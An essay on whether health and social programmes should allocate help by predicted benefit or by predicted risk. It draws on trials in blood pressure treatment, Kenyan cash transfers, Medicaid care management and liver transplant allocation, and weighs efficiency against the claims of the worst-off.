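A health service could give care to the people who would benefit most, instead of aiming for a particular level of risk. Benefit means the difference between a person's risk without treatment and their risk with it. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, the highest-risk patients benefit most, because a risk of 60% falls by 15 percentage points and a risk of 5% by about one. But often the people at highest risk are not the ones who benefit most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a study of unemployed Americans in which the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much job services helped.

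The argument for allocating by benefit is that the same budget can prevent more harm. Inoue (2025), in *The High-benefit Approach*, reports a later analysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points among people whom a model expected to benefit, but by only 1.65 points among people chosen for high blood pressure. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied cash transfers in Kenya and found that choosing recipients based only on poverty was unattractive unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution.

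*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares allocating by risk with allocating by benefit, using five randomised trials on subjects ranging from job training to acupuncture. Allocating by benefit did much better when the estimates of benefit were simulated to be accurate. For allocating by risk to do better, a planner typically had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th. But the simulated estimates used people's actual outcomes, which no real programme would know in advance. With only the information available beforehand, allocating by benefit was clearly better in just one trial, on class sizes in Tennessee.

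*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested benefit ranking in a working health programme. The study followed 9,266 high-risk patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics contacted patients in order of predicted risk, and others switched to ordering them by predicted benefit. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, a reduction of about half from the expected number.

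This estimate is probably too high. The programme reached only 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 patient-months. Averaged over all patients, that accounts for about 64 of the 92.4, so something other than contact with the programme may explain the rest. The clinics were not randomised, and all but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme.

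The same study illustrates the main moral objection. Only 20.4% of the patients in the top third of one ranking were also in the top third of the other. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer diagnoses and fewer illnesses, which moved sicker patients down the list. Someone with the worst prospects may have the strongest claim to help, even if help achieves less for them. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that they judge policies only by outcomes in their comparison, and that a planner with other moral aims may prefer to target vulnerable people directly. Inoue suggests looking for other treatments for high-risk people who are unlikely to benefit from the standard one, rather than continuing it.

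Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, as with prediction under interventions. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compares a simple method with one that corrects for hidden differences between treated and untreated people. The two methods largely agreed on how people would fare without treatment (correlation 0.878), but their estimates of how much each person would gain from treatment were almost uncorrelated (0.003).

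Liver transplant systems use both approaches. Since 2006, Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, has ranked patients by a score that reflects their risk of dying without a transplant, according to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*. The United Kingdom has ranked them by expected years of life gained since March 2018. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that this rule reduced deaths on the waiting list in a simulation and gave the most years of life overall. Most countries have relied on urgency, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains.

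A programme can start by giving help according to need and learn how much that help benefits people while it runs. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) finds that choosing some recipients partly at random makes it possible to measure a programme's average effect while still giving most of the help to people with high predicted need.

Stacked scores could also give a rough measure of benefit. If the first score for a record is 80% and the second is 60%, acting on the first score lowered risk by 20 percentage points on average, provided the scores are accurate and nothing else has changed. A hospital that also recorded treatments could use this measure to direct more care to the patients who benefit from it, but it would no longer be aiming for the same risk for everyone.
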